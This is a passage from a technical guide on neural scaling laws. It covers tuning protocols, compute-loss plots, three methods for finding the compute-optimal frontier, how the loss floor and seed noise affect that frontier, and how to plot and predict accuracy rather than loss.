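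The table starts near 0.85 instead of 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues got a raw exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they kept their tuned hyperparameters but went back to the old warmup and parameter count. So the gap between the published exponents comes mainly from warmup and parameter counting, and tuning accounts for the difference between Kaplan's raw and corrected values.

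Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, learning-rate schedules that didn't match the length of each run. Matching them moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent reached 0.5 without any decay. Decay did lower the loss, and by more at larger compute budgets. A plot of runs without decay can therefore give the right split of compute between model size and data while understating how much extra compute helps. Shortening the warmup and tuning the hyperparameters each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at large ones.

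Tuning may also explain a disagreement about the model-size exponent for jets. An earlier study by ATLAS, one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, found an exponent of 0.10. With tuned hyperparameters and more data, the jet researchers obtained 0.49 to 0.55 from three fitting methods. Because both the tuning and the amount of data changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

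### A tuning protocol for a small laboratory

The protocol below uses the three fully connected networks from earlier sections, with widths 128, 512 and 2,048. Each trial trains one network for 20 passes over 60,000 images.

1. Fix the optimiser and the shape of the schedule for all settings. Set the warmup as a share of each run, not as a fixed number of steps, and cool down over the last 20 percent.
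2. Use μP or one of its successors, with the narrowest network as the base.
3. Search at width 128 with about 64 random configurations. Draw the learning rate and weight decay on logarithmic scales, and add cooldown branches at several budgets. Choose the best configuration separately for each budget.
4. Double the number of trials until the last doubling lowers the best loss by less than the gaps you want to interpret.
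5. Test the transfer with five learning rates at width 512 and three at width 2,048, each a factor of two apart. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range. If it differs from the rate at width 128, tune each width separately.
6. Repeat the learning-rate sweep at the smallest and largest dataset sizes, and interpolate on logarithmic axes for the sizes between them.
7. Train the chosen configurations again with new random seeds before plotting them, because the best of 64 trials is partly lucky.

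Not counting any branches, the trials in steps 3 and 5 take about as much compute as five runs at width 2,048. The 64 trials at width 128 account for only 1.3 of those five, so cutting them would save little.

### Signs of under-tuning in a plot

The clearest warning that some models were poorly scheduled or tuned is a ragged frontier, where the best losses at each compute budget don't follow a smooth curve. Porian and colleagues found that a smooth power law with a floor fitted the best losses of their tuned runs and extrapolated well, but it extrapolated poorly for their other experiments. A new model with 901 million parameters, trained at a larger budget, had a loss on the predicted trend.

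A smooth frontier can still be wrong at one end. If it is unusually steep at small budgets and then flattens, the small models may be under-tuned. If a wider network has a higher loss than a narrower one after the same number of fresh examples, the likely causes are a poor learning rate or too few steps, since overfitting is unlikely when no data repeat. Points from runs of only a few hundred steps are suspect at any width.

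A paper's text often gives stronger evidence of poor tuning than its plots. Signs that some models could have reached a lower loss include one learning rate for all widths without μP, a warmup of fixed length, and a best value at the edge of the search range. Authors can help readers judge the tuning by publishing the loss of every trial. If a quarter of the trials at some width come close to the best one, the search probably got near the lowest possible loss. A longer search may well find a lower loss if no other trial comes close to the best.

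## Drawing the plot and finding the best result at each budget

Each finished, tuned run is one point on a plot of final loss against training compute. Finding the frontier, the lowest loss at each compute budget, takes more care than plotting the points because the usual methods can give different answers from the same runs.

### Drawing the plot

1. Put training compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. If the excess loss falls as a power of compute, it forms a straight line on these axes.
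2. Draw one marker for each finished run, at the compute it used and the loss it ended with. If you also draw losses from partway through runs, make them faint lines.
3. Draw the plot twice. In the left panel, colour the markers by model size and join the runs of each size. In the right panel, colour the same markers by dataset size and join the runs that share a dataset.
4. Show every seed as a small, pale marker and the average over seeds as a solid one.
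5. Write the number of passes next to each marker, unless every run made a single pass.
6. Draw the frontier on top, and make it dashed wherever it extends beyond the measured runs.

Several figures in *How to scale your HEP ML models* use the two-panel layout. The left panel shows which model size is best at each budget, and the right panel shows how much data that model needed.

Plots that include runs with repeated data should show a separate frontier for each dataset size as well as the overall one. The jet researchers plotted an earlier classifier with 86 million parameters, trained with several passes over about 7.7 billion jets. It lies above the frontier of single-pass runs, so a smaller model with more fresh data could have reached the same loss with less compute. But the earlier classifier was trained to get the best result from a fixed dataset, so the single-pass frontier is the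 wrong comparison.

### A worked grid

Suppose that a family of networks, trained for a single pass, follows the law

L = 0.1 + 10/√N + 10/√D.

The table gives the loss for three model sizes and three dataset sizes.

| Parameters (N) | D = 10⁴ | D = 10⁵ | D = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.300 | 0.232 | 0.210 |
| 10⁵ | 0.232 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| 10⁶ | 0.210 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

The three settings on the diagonal from bottom left to top right all have N × D = 10¹⁰, so each uses 6 × 10¹⁰ operations and they lie on one vertical line in the plot. The balanced setting has a loss of 0.163, with both penalties at 0.032. The two lopsided settings each have a loss of 0.21, with one penalty at 0.1 and the other at 0.01.

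The optimum is at N = D only because this law is symmetric in N and D. Under the general additive law, the optimum is where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty.

The frontier of this family is L* = 0.1 + 20/(N × D)^(1/4). The nine runs match it only at some budgets. At N × D = 10⁹, both available settings have a loss of 0.232, but a network with 31,600 parameters trained on 31,600 examples would reach 0.212. At 10⁸ and 10¹², the grid contains only one setting each, so that setting is on the measured frontier by default. A square grid properly tests the split between model size and data only in the middle of the budget range. It's better to choose the compute budgets first and then train several splits at each one.

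### Subtracting the floor

The frontier is a straight line on logarithmic axes only after subtracting the correct floor. The table shows the slope of the frontier from the worked example after subtracting three different floors.

| Range of N × D | Nothing subtracted | Floor of 0.10 (correct) | Floor of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ to 10⁸ | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
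| 10¹⁰ to 10¹² | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | −0.03 | −0.25 | undefined |

If the assumed floor is too low, the line flattens to the right, as if more compute were ceasing to help. If it is too high, the line steepens and then disappears once the loss drops below the assumed floor, because the difference is negative and has no logarithm. The three columns are close together at small budgets, so low-compute runs give little information about the floor.

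Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, showed that the power law that best fits a learning curve may not best predict results at larger dataset sizes. They trained a vision transformer on up to 500 million images and measured its error rate on another image task. A power law with a fitted floor matched the curve almost equally well with exponents anywhere from −0.24 to −0.40, because a higher floor compensates for a steeper slope. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 gave the most accurate predictions for runs of one to two billion images.

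"Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision" recommends judging a fit by how well it predicts runs that weren't used to make it. Its tests fitted each curve up to half of its maximum length and predicted the rest. The paper also proposes a formula with one more constant, for curves that haven't yet settled into a power law. This formula predicted the later points better than three older ones across image classification, translation and language modelling.

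It makes sense to subtract a floor from the loss if you know the floor from how the data were made, or if the frontier has clearly begun to flatten. Otherwise, it is better to plot the raw loss. If you also show the excess loss, the plot should state the floor and include lines for a slightly higher and a slightly lower floor.

### The lower edge of all the curves

Hoffmann and colleagues introduced three methods for finding the frontier. The simplest takes the lower edge of the plotted runs, keeping a run only if its loss is lower than that of every run that used less compute. It then fits straight lines to the model sizes and dataset sizes of the remaining runs against compute, on logarithmic axes.

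This method needs no formula for the loss, but it needs many runs. Hoffmann and colleagues divided each factor of ten in compute into 250 bins and kept the best model in each. McLeish and colleagues found that this worked badly for their 22 models because many bins contained only poor ones. They instead took the lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath all the points, and fitted only the runs that it touches. The hull ignores most poor runs, but it also cuts straight across any real bump in the frontier.

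### Equal-compute slices

The second method fixes a compute budget C, trains models of several sizes N on D = C/(6N) examples each, and fits a parabola to their losses against log N. The lowest point of the parabola is the estimated best model size, N*. This is repeated at several budgets, and the slope of a line fitted to log N* against log C is the exponent of the power law relating N* to C.

The true curve in each slice is only approximately a parabola. Czech and colleagues showed that the method gives exactly the right answer on noise-free data if α equals β and the slices are centred on the optimum. If α and β differ, the curve is lopsided and the estimated best model size is wrong by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent for how best size grows with budget is still right. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the error in size is about 0.3 percent if the slice runs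 from half to twice the best size, and a few percent if it runs from a sixteenth to 16 times.

Errors are larger when a slice is not centred on the optimum. In the worked example, suppose the slice at N × D = 10¹⁰ contains networks of 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters, with losses of 0.163, 0.210 and 0.419. The parabola through these points has its minimum at 163,000 parameters, 63 percent above the true optimum of 100,000. The loss at that size is 0.002 above the frontier, but reaching that loss takes about 13 percent more compute than with the balanced setting. If the slices drift further off centre as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too.

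When Czech and colleagues discarded the slices of the published Llama 3 runs that were off centre or hardly curved, the parabola method gave almost the same allocation as a fit of the whole surface. A good approach is to train a wide slice first, then add runs around its lowest point and fit only those.

### A fit of the whole loss surface

The third method fits the additive law to all the runs at once, including those far from the frontier, and calculates the frontier from the fitted constants, with N* growing as C^(β/(α+β)). It also predicts the loss for combinations of model size and dataset size that nobody has trained.

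The five constants are hard to estimate, however. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted the law to three sets of language-model runs. The fitting software improves an initial guess step by step, and on their own runs the result depended heavily on that guess. They suspect that the software often stops at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

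Czech and colleagues avoid this problem by searching only over α and β. For any fixed α and β, the law is a weighted sum with weights E, A and B, so software can solve for those three directly. With only two values left to search, a computer can check a dense grid of them.

Many combinations of constants fit the data almost equally well, so even a perfect search can't remove the ambiguity. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a procedure that finds the whole family of near-optimal fits and calculates upper and lower bounds on their predictions at larger scales. Those bounds show the uncertainty better than the single best curve does.

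### How well the three methods agree

The jet researchers applied all three methods to the same runs of their jet classifier, using the total loss over its five training tasks. The best model size grew as C^0.52 according to the lower edge, C^0.55 according to the slices and C^0.49 according to the surface fit, with uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.03 in the exponents. The exponents agree well, but over a thousandfold increase in budget, the highest and lowest give model sizes that differ by a factor of 1.5.

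They also tested the methods on a problem with a known floor. A fixed network with random weights, the teacher, produced the correct outputs, and the researchers added random noise to them. Networks of various widths, the students, learned to imitate the teacher from fresh examples at every step. No student can predict the noise, so the floor equals the noise variance, 0.01.

All three methods gave about the same split, with model size and data each growing roughly as √C, but their estimates of the floor differed. The surface fit put it at 0.011, about 10 percent too high, and its frontier was below the measured one in the middle of the plot. The measured frontier falls steeply at first, then follows a straight line, and bends only very close to the floor, and a single set of constants couldn't match all three parts. A power law with a floor, fitted only to the last part, gave a floor of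 0.0101.

The straight part of the frontier didn't show where the floor would be. The full jet classifier's frontier is still in that part, so the researchers don't consider its floor reliable. They recommend using the lower edge and the slices rather than the surface fit, because neither requires assumptions about the loss away from the frontier.

McLeish and colleagues have evidence to the contrary from refitting the exponent of model size against compute to different selections of their saved checkpoints.

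| Checkpoints used | Lower edge (convex hull) | Surface fit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Over 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| After a cooldown | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The surface fit hardly changed, while the exponent from the lower edge ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. The largest model had 2 billion parameters, so every checkpoint past 120 billion tokens had seen at least 60 tokens per parameter, about three times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The selection probably didn't include the best settings at those budgets, which likely explains the outlier.

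A stable answer can still be wrong, and on the full set of checkpoints the two methods' exponents differ by 0.24. It's worth running at least two methods on any grid. If their exponents differ by more than the stated uncertainties, the difference is a more realistic error bar.

### Where model size starts to matter

You can't find the best model size with any of these methods if the dataset is too small for model size to matter. In the small-network test described earlier, a network eight units wide traced the whole frontier below about 10⁵ jets. This is easy to see in the two panels, where the frontier keeps the colour of the narrowest network on the left but changes colour steadily on the right as the dataset grows. Those runs show how the loss falls with more data, but not how model size should grow.

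The threshold depends on the task and the inputs. For the full jet classifier, even a model with about 10,000 parameters kept improving steeply up to a few hundred million jets. With a dataset of that size, runs can trace the frontier only up to about 10¹⁷ operations, where model size has barely begun to matter. The jet researchers also repeated the small-network test with jets compressed to between 8 and 128 numbers. Keeping more numbers made a lower loss possible, but reaching it took more compute.

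It's worth counting the model sizes on the frontier before fitting an exponent. If there is only one, the frontier shows how performance changes with data at that size, but not how to split compute between model size and data. That size may be the smallest in the grid, so it's worth training a smaller network to check whether it would do better.

### Noise pulls the frontier down

Each run's loss depends partly on its random seed, so the lower edge of the plot favors runs with lucky seeds. Suppose several settings have the same true loss and the noise between seeds follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. On average, the lowest of two results is 0.56s below the true loss, the lowest of five is 1.16s below, and the lowest of ten is 1.54s below.

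In the worked example at N × D = 10¹⁰, noise of 0.005 and ten roughly equal settings would put the measured frontier 0.008 too low. The true frontier would reach that value only with 1.7 times the compute. The bias grows with the number of runs at each budget, so if a plot has many runs at small budgets and a few at large ones, its frontier is too low on the left and looks flatter than it should.

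Noise of 0.005 in the loss can also easily shift the model size that appears best by a factor of two, because doubling the model size and halving the data at that budget raises the true loss by only 0.004.

Averaging the loss over seeds before taking the minimum reduces the influence of lucky runs. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, estimated the average loss from five seeds per model and took the frontier from those averages. If running five seeds for every setting takes too much compute, an alternative is to choose the best settings with one seed, train them again with new seeds, and plot only the new results. Fitting a smooth curve through each slice also makes the result less sensitive to a single lucky run.

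### When the best setting is on the edge of the grid

If the best model in a slice is the largest or smallest one trained, the true optimum may lie outside the grid. If it does, the frontier is too high at that budget, and any exponent fitted to it partly reflects the choice of grid.

Li and colleagues showed that the predicted optimum depends on which runs are included in the fit. A common rule of thumb, based on the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. When Li and colleagues fitted the law only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the predicted optimum for budgets above 10²² operations was below 18. When they used only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Removing the largest models also shifted the predicted optimum a lot.

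Each slice should include at least one model that is clearly too small and one that is clearly too large, so that the best size lies between them. Frontier points on the edge of the grid should have hollow markers in the plot and be left out of any fit for the best model size.

### Reading the plot sideways

A vertical gap between two curves is hard to interpret, because the same difference in loss can correspond to very different amounts of compute. In the worked example at N × D = 10¹⁰, a lopsided run has a loss 0.047 above the frontier. The frontier reaches the same loss at N × D = 1.1 × 10⁹, so the lopsided run used about nine times the compute it needed. At N × D = 10¹⁴, the same gap would mean about 5,000 times the compute needed.

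The compute ratio expresses a result as the compute a baseline needs to reach the same loss, divided by the baseline's total compute. A ratio of 0.11 means the baseline could have matched the result with 11 percent of its compute.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare language models trained with a new method to ordinary ones. The calculation has four steps.

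1. Measure the baseline's validation loss about 100 times during training, at equal intervals.
2. Fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps, to the measurements from all seeds together.
3. Invert it, which gives s = (A/L)^(1/α) − s₀, the number of steps at which the baseline reaches a loss of L.
4. Divide the result for the new model's loss by the average result for the baselines' own final losses.

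The last step uses the fitted value for the baseline instead of its real number of steps, so an error in the fit affects both numbers being compared and largely cancels. Steps can stand in for compute here because all the baseline runs in one fit have the same model size. A plot with several widths has to use operations instead.

The formula has no loss floor, so the ratio stays finite when a new model beats the baseline. Ratios above 1 are extrapolations, however, and if the real curve flattens towards a floor, the baseline would need more compute than the formula predicts. Ratios below 1 are more reliable because the baseline reached those losses.

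The baseline losses also come from partway through a run, so the calculated ratio is too high if the learning rate hadn't yet decayed. The frontier of finished runs is a better reference if there are enough of them. Roland and colleagues' error bars cover the variation between seeds of the new model, but not the uncertainty in the baseline curve.

### Checking the runs by collapsing their curves

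Another check uses whole loss curves instead of final losses. Qiu and colleagues trained each model for its estimated compute-optimal length, then rescaled its curve. At each point, they divided the compute by the run's total compute and the excess loss by the run's final excess loss, so every curve ends at 1 on both axes. In a well-designed series of runs, the rescaled curves for all model sizes coincide.

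The worked law shows why. At the optimum, N = D, so the size penalty and the final data penalty are equal. After a fraction x of the run, with a constant learning rate, the excess loss relative to its final value is

(x^(−1/2) + 1)/2.

The curves no longer depend on model size. A quarter of the way through training, every model's excess loss is 1.5 times its final value, whether it has 10⁴ parameters or 10⁶.

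The two models' values no longer match if the floor or the data exponent is wrong. Subtracting a floor of 0.09 instead of 0.1 changes the value at the quarter mark to 1.48 for the smaller model and 1.33 for the larger. If the data grow as N^1.2 instead of N, starting from the same smaller model, the larger model's value falls to 1.39.

Qiu and colleagues saw the same effects in real training. They tested transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on generated images and on records of chess games, and fully connected networks on an artificial regression task. The curves stopped matching when they set the floor far from its fitted value, raised the exponent for the growth of the chess data from 1.02, the estimated optimum, to 1.2, or used one learning rate for all widths instead of μP. With the single learning rate, the curves failed to match even at small sizes, where the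 final losses were almost the same as with μP, so comparing the curves can reveal a problem before it appears on the compute plot.

With a learning rate that decays to zero, the curves of different models matched more closely than repeated runs of a single model normally do. Dividing each run's loss by its final value removes much of the random variation between runs, so the check doesn't need many seeds.

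However, the curves also match if every model trains for the same multiple of its optimal length. In the worked example, a series with D = 4N would collapse perfectly although none of its runs is on the frontier. The collapse confirms that dataset size scales correctly with model size, but an equal-compute slice is still needed to check whether the training lengths are optimal.

### What papers leave out

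Readers can seldom repeat any of these checks on published results. Li and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on scaling and counted how many reported the details needed to reproduce their results.

| Reported | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| How the models were trained | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the law | 36 |
| How the models were evaluated | 29 |
| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
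| Analysis code | 19 |
| Losses or model checkpoints | 17 |

Fifteen of the papers don't explain how they counted parameters or operations, and most don't meaningfully test their law. These omissions matter because nearly every choice Li and colleagues varied in their fits changed the result, including which runs they kept, which starting guess they used and whether they included checkpoints from partway through training.

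The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per run, listing the model size, number of unique examples, number of passes, compute, seed and final loss. It takes up little space, and readers can use it to redraw both panels, try another floor or extract the frontier with a different method. The table should also include runs left out of the fit, with the reason.

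## Plotting accuracy instead of loss

Papers often plot accuracy instead of loss because many readers care more about how often a model is right, but this can make the same runs look quite different. Accuracy can only range from 0 to 100 percent, and it depends only on whether the model's top answer is correct. If a model raises its probability for the correct answer from 10 to 40 percent but still gives 45 percent to a wrong answer, the loss on that example falls from 2.3 to 0.9 and the accuracy doesn't change. A small further improvement then makes the top answer correct.

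The table shows how this can distort a curve for a hypothetical family of models. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss L by 0.25, and accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(6(L − 2))).

| Relative compute | Loss | Accuracy | Log-odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.2% | −6.0 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 1.1% | −4.5 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 4.7% | −3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 18.2% | −1.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 50.0% | 0.0 |
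| 100,000 | 1.75 | 81.8% | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 1.50 | 95.3% | 3.0 |
| 10 million | 1.25 | 98.9% | 4.5 |

The loss fell by the same amount at every step, but accuracy barely rose across the three smallest models, climbed sharply across the next three, and leveled off in the last two. Someone who saw only the accuracy of the three smallest models might conclude that compute hardly helps.

Real benchmarks behave in a similar way. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested a series of language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed near zero for models trained with up to about 10²² operations, and reached 25.9 percent for the model trained with 10²³. Tasks with several steps are especially prone to this pattern. If each problem takes ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets 80 percent of steps right solves 11 percent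 of the problems, and one that gets 95 percent right solves 60 percent.

### Accuracy, log error or log-odds

The main alternatives to plain accuracy are the error rate on a logarithmic scale and the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error. The table compares how far the same improvements move a point on each axis.

| Improvement in accuracy | Accuracy | Log error (base 10) | Log-odds |
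|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 points | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 points | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 point | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent cuts the error from 10 to 5 percent, and raising it from 98 to 99 percent cuts the error from 2 to 1 percent. Both changes halve the number of mistakes, so they look the same size on a log error axis, but on an accuracy axis the first looks five times as large. Log error is therefore a good choice for image classifiers and other models that are mostly right. It hides almost all progress at low accuracy, where going from 1 to 2 percent doubles the number of correct answers but barely changes the error.

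Log-odds spread out both ends of the accuracy scale, so they suit a grid with both very weak and very strong settings. They are undefined at exactly 0 or 100 percent accuracy and are harder to explain. Labeling the axis with the matching accuracies can make a log-odds or log-error plot easier to read.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) rescales accuracy Q to (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With four options and a guessing rate of 25 percent, an accuracy of 62.5 percent becomes 0.5. The paper estimates the guessing rate by averaging the scores of ten tiny models.

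Errors in the test labels can also limit the accuracy a model can reach. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 99 percent, so a plot of log error against compute flattens near 1 percent error however much compute is used. Subtracting an assumed 1 percent from the error requires choosing a floor, just as with the loss.

### Error against the number of examples

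For a fixed model, researchers often describe test error with an extended power law:

error = a + b × n^γ

Here n is the number of training examples, a is the error that remains with unlimited data, and γ is negative. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, found that this law fitted the error of image classifiers very well, but that the estimate of each of its three constants was unstable. When they repeatedly fitted the law to four points from one classifier, redrawing the points each time to imitate the variation between runs, the estimate of a varied widely.

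As in fits to loss curves, a higher floor can offset a steeper slope. For example, the made-up error curves 10 + 200n^(−0.5) and 5.9 + 154.8n^(−0.4), with error in percent and n in examples per class, differ by less than half a percentage point between n = 50 and n = 400. A little noise could therefore make either one the better fit over that range.

Hoiem and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two more stable numbers, both measured at a chosen dataset size N. One is the error there, e_N. The other is the data-reliance, β_N = −2bγN^γ, which measures how strongly the error depends on the amount of data. If the dataset grows by a factor of d, the error becomes roughly

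e_N + (1/√d − 1) × β_N.

Quadrupling the data lowers the error by about half of β_N, and using a quarter of the data raises it by about β_N. Both made-up curves have an error of 20 percent at 400 examples per class, and their data-reliance is 10 and 11.3, so these two numbers correctly reflect how similar the curves are.

For a grid of widths and dataset sizes, error and data-reliance can be estimated separately for each width. If a wider network has a similar error but a larger data-reliance, it should do better with more data and worse with less. The law doesn't include compute or the number of passes over the data, so the fairness of the comparison depends on how long each run was trained.

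### Loss and accuracy late in training

During repeated passes over the same data, the test loss can rise while accuracy holds steady or improves, because the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a classifier gets 90 percent of the test examples right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.1 on the rest. Its loss is 0.43. After more training, it gets 91 percent right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on those and 0.001 on the rest. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but the loss has risen to 0.63, nearly all of it from the mistakes.

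*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports a classifier whose validation loss was lowest around passes 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. Its accuracy fell only from 74.8 to 73.6 percent between pass 6 and pass 9.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits validation loss into calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true frequencies, and refinement error, which measures how poorly the model tells the classes apart. In an 18-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest values at different epochs, and the total loss was lowest at an epoch that minimized neither.

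The calibration part of the loss can largely be repaired. Temperature scaling multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number, chosen on held-out data, and converts the results back into probabilities. This can remove much of the loss from overconfidence without changing accuracy, because the ranking of the answers stays the same. Berta and colleagues rescale the predictions after every pass through the training data, stop where the rescaled loss is lowest, and keep the rescaling. This gave a lower test loss than ordinary early stopping across several kinds of model and data.

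Accuracy and loss also diverge in language models, on a larger scale. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary language model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion unique tokens. On multiple-choice questions, they tracked the loss on the correct option and the average loss on the wrong ones. Once the model began to overfit, both losses rose, but the gap between them kept widening. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option has the lowest loss, so it can keep improving while the validation loss gets worse. However, with 0.5 billion unique tokens and 192 passes, benchmark performance did eventually decline.

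The choice of metric can change the epoch budget by a large factor. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), the validation loss of an ordinary language model began to rise at about 10,000 steps, but its accuracy on two benchmarks began to fall only at about 30,000. Early stopping on accuracy would have allowed about three times as much training compute as early stopping on loss. A plot of accuracy at checkpoints chosen by loss will show such a setting at too little compute and probably too low an accuracy.

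It's best to choose checkpoints by the metric being plotted. A paper that plots both loss and accuracy can select a checkpoint for each and report the passes and compute for both. Validation accuracy is noisier than validation loss, so the rescaled loss of Berta and colleagues is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when the validation set is small.

There is also evidence that repeating data need not change how accuracy relates to loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained language models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some on one pass over fresh text, some on many passes over the same text, and some on text paraphrased by another model. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against validation loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. They tuned the weight decay, with values up to 1.6, and the loss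 was still falling in many of the runs on repeated data, whereas the model that Ni and colleagues followed was well past its lowest loss. Loss probably predicts accuracy well until overfitting begins, and for a while afterwards accuracy is higher than the loss would suggest.

### Predicting accuracy from compute

Because loss changes more smoothly than accuracy, researchers often predict accuracy in two stages. They fit a law from compute to loss, then a curve from loss to accuracy. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses this method to compare text datasets without training a large model on each. It fits a power law with a floor to the final losses of models with up to about 1 billion parameters, then a logistic curve from loss to benchmark accuracy. The first curve gives the predicted loss at the target compute, and the second converts that loss to an accuracy.

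Any error in the predicted loss carries over to the predicted accuracy, so two-stage predictions are least reliable where accuracy is rising fastest. In the hypothetical family above, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss changes the accuracy by almost 15 points near 50 percent, but by less than 1 point near 99 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues compared the two-stage method with a direct law from compute C to accuracy Q:

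−log Q = A/C^α

This gives an S-shaped curve without using the loss. Near the ceiling, −log Q nearly equals the error rate, so the law becomes an ordinary power law in the error. They trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted each method to the runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The table gives the average error over twelve benchmarks.

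| Method | Average error in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct power law in −log accuracy | 1.5 points |
| Direct law with a bend in the curve | 2.0 points |
| Two stages, linear link from loss to accuracy | 4.4 points |
| Two stages, logistic link | 4.7 points |

They also fitted a version for grids where model size and data both vary, −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, which is the additive law without a floor. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. For the direct power law, they kept only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore can't make predictions for a benchmark on which every small model scores below that threshold.

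Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard curve to the GSM8K accuracy of models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. Its prediction for a model trained with 10²³ operations was 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. They then made the benchmark gradually easier, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of each token. This raised the small models' scores above zero, and a single function of compute and the amount of help fitted all the results.

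Setting the help to zero in that curve gives a forecast for the original benchmark. The forecast from the version with the stronger model was within 3 points of the actual accuracy, using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. Across three benchmarks and several model families, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires worked solutions or a good enough stronger model, and many classification tasks have neither.

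*How to scale your HEP ML models* uses two stages for a measure that physicists care about more than accuracy. The tagger gives each jet a score, and physicists set a threshold that keeps 70 percent of the jets from bottom quarks. Background rejection is the inverse of the share of other jets that also get through, so a rejection of 200 means that one in 200 does. The jet researchers fitted

R(L) = A × e^(BL) + R₀

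to the measured rejection R and loss L of their models, then read the loss at each budget from the compute frontier. Rejection has no upper limit, and apart from the sign, its logarithm is the same as the log error axis. Plots of it don't flatten the way accuracy does, but a small error in an extrapolated loss becomes a proportional error in rejection, which is large in absolute terms for the best models.

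### How reliably accuracy follows loss

Both stages can fit well on one benchmark and fail on another. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed a simple smooth function of validation loss on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, accuracy fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

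Experimental details also affected the results. On a question-answering task, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured validation loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Another task had an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in a second study, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. A third task seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, which can happen with any small grid. The 39 percent comes from one study's tasks and models, so it is a reason to check each benchmark rather than a general success rate.

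The relationship between loss and downstream performance is more regular when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 language model checkpoints in *LLMs on the Line*. Models trained on the same source of text with similar losses had closely matching results on downstream tasks, whatever their size or architecture, and the choice of tokenizer made only a small difference. Changing the training text shifted the relationship. They measured downstream performance as the loss on the correct answers, which followed a smooth law even on a task where the model's accuracy never rose above chance.

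In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), 28 small models trained separately with various sizes and token counts largely fell on one performance curve for each of 12 tasks, although on four of the tasks they did little better than guessing.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because models with equal loss can have equal accuracy even if the curve relating loss to accuracy is bumpy or flat. In a grid where every dataset is a random subset of one source, a better loss will therefore usually come with better accuracy where the curve is rising. If two settings have the same loss but clearly different accuracy, overfitting is the first thing to check, followed by sampling error.

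### Sampling error

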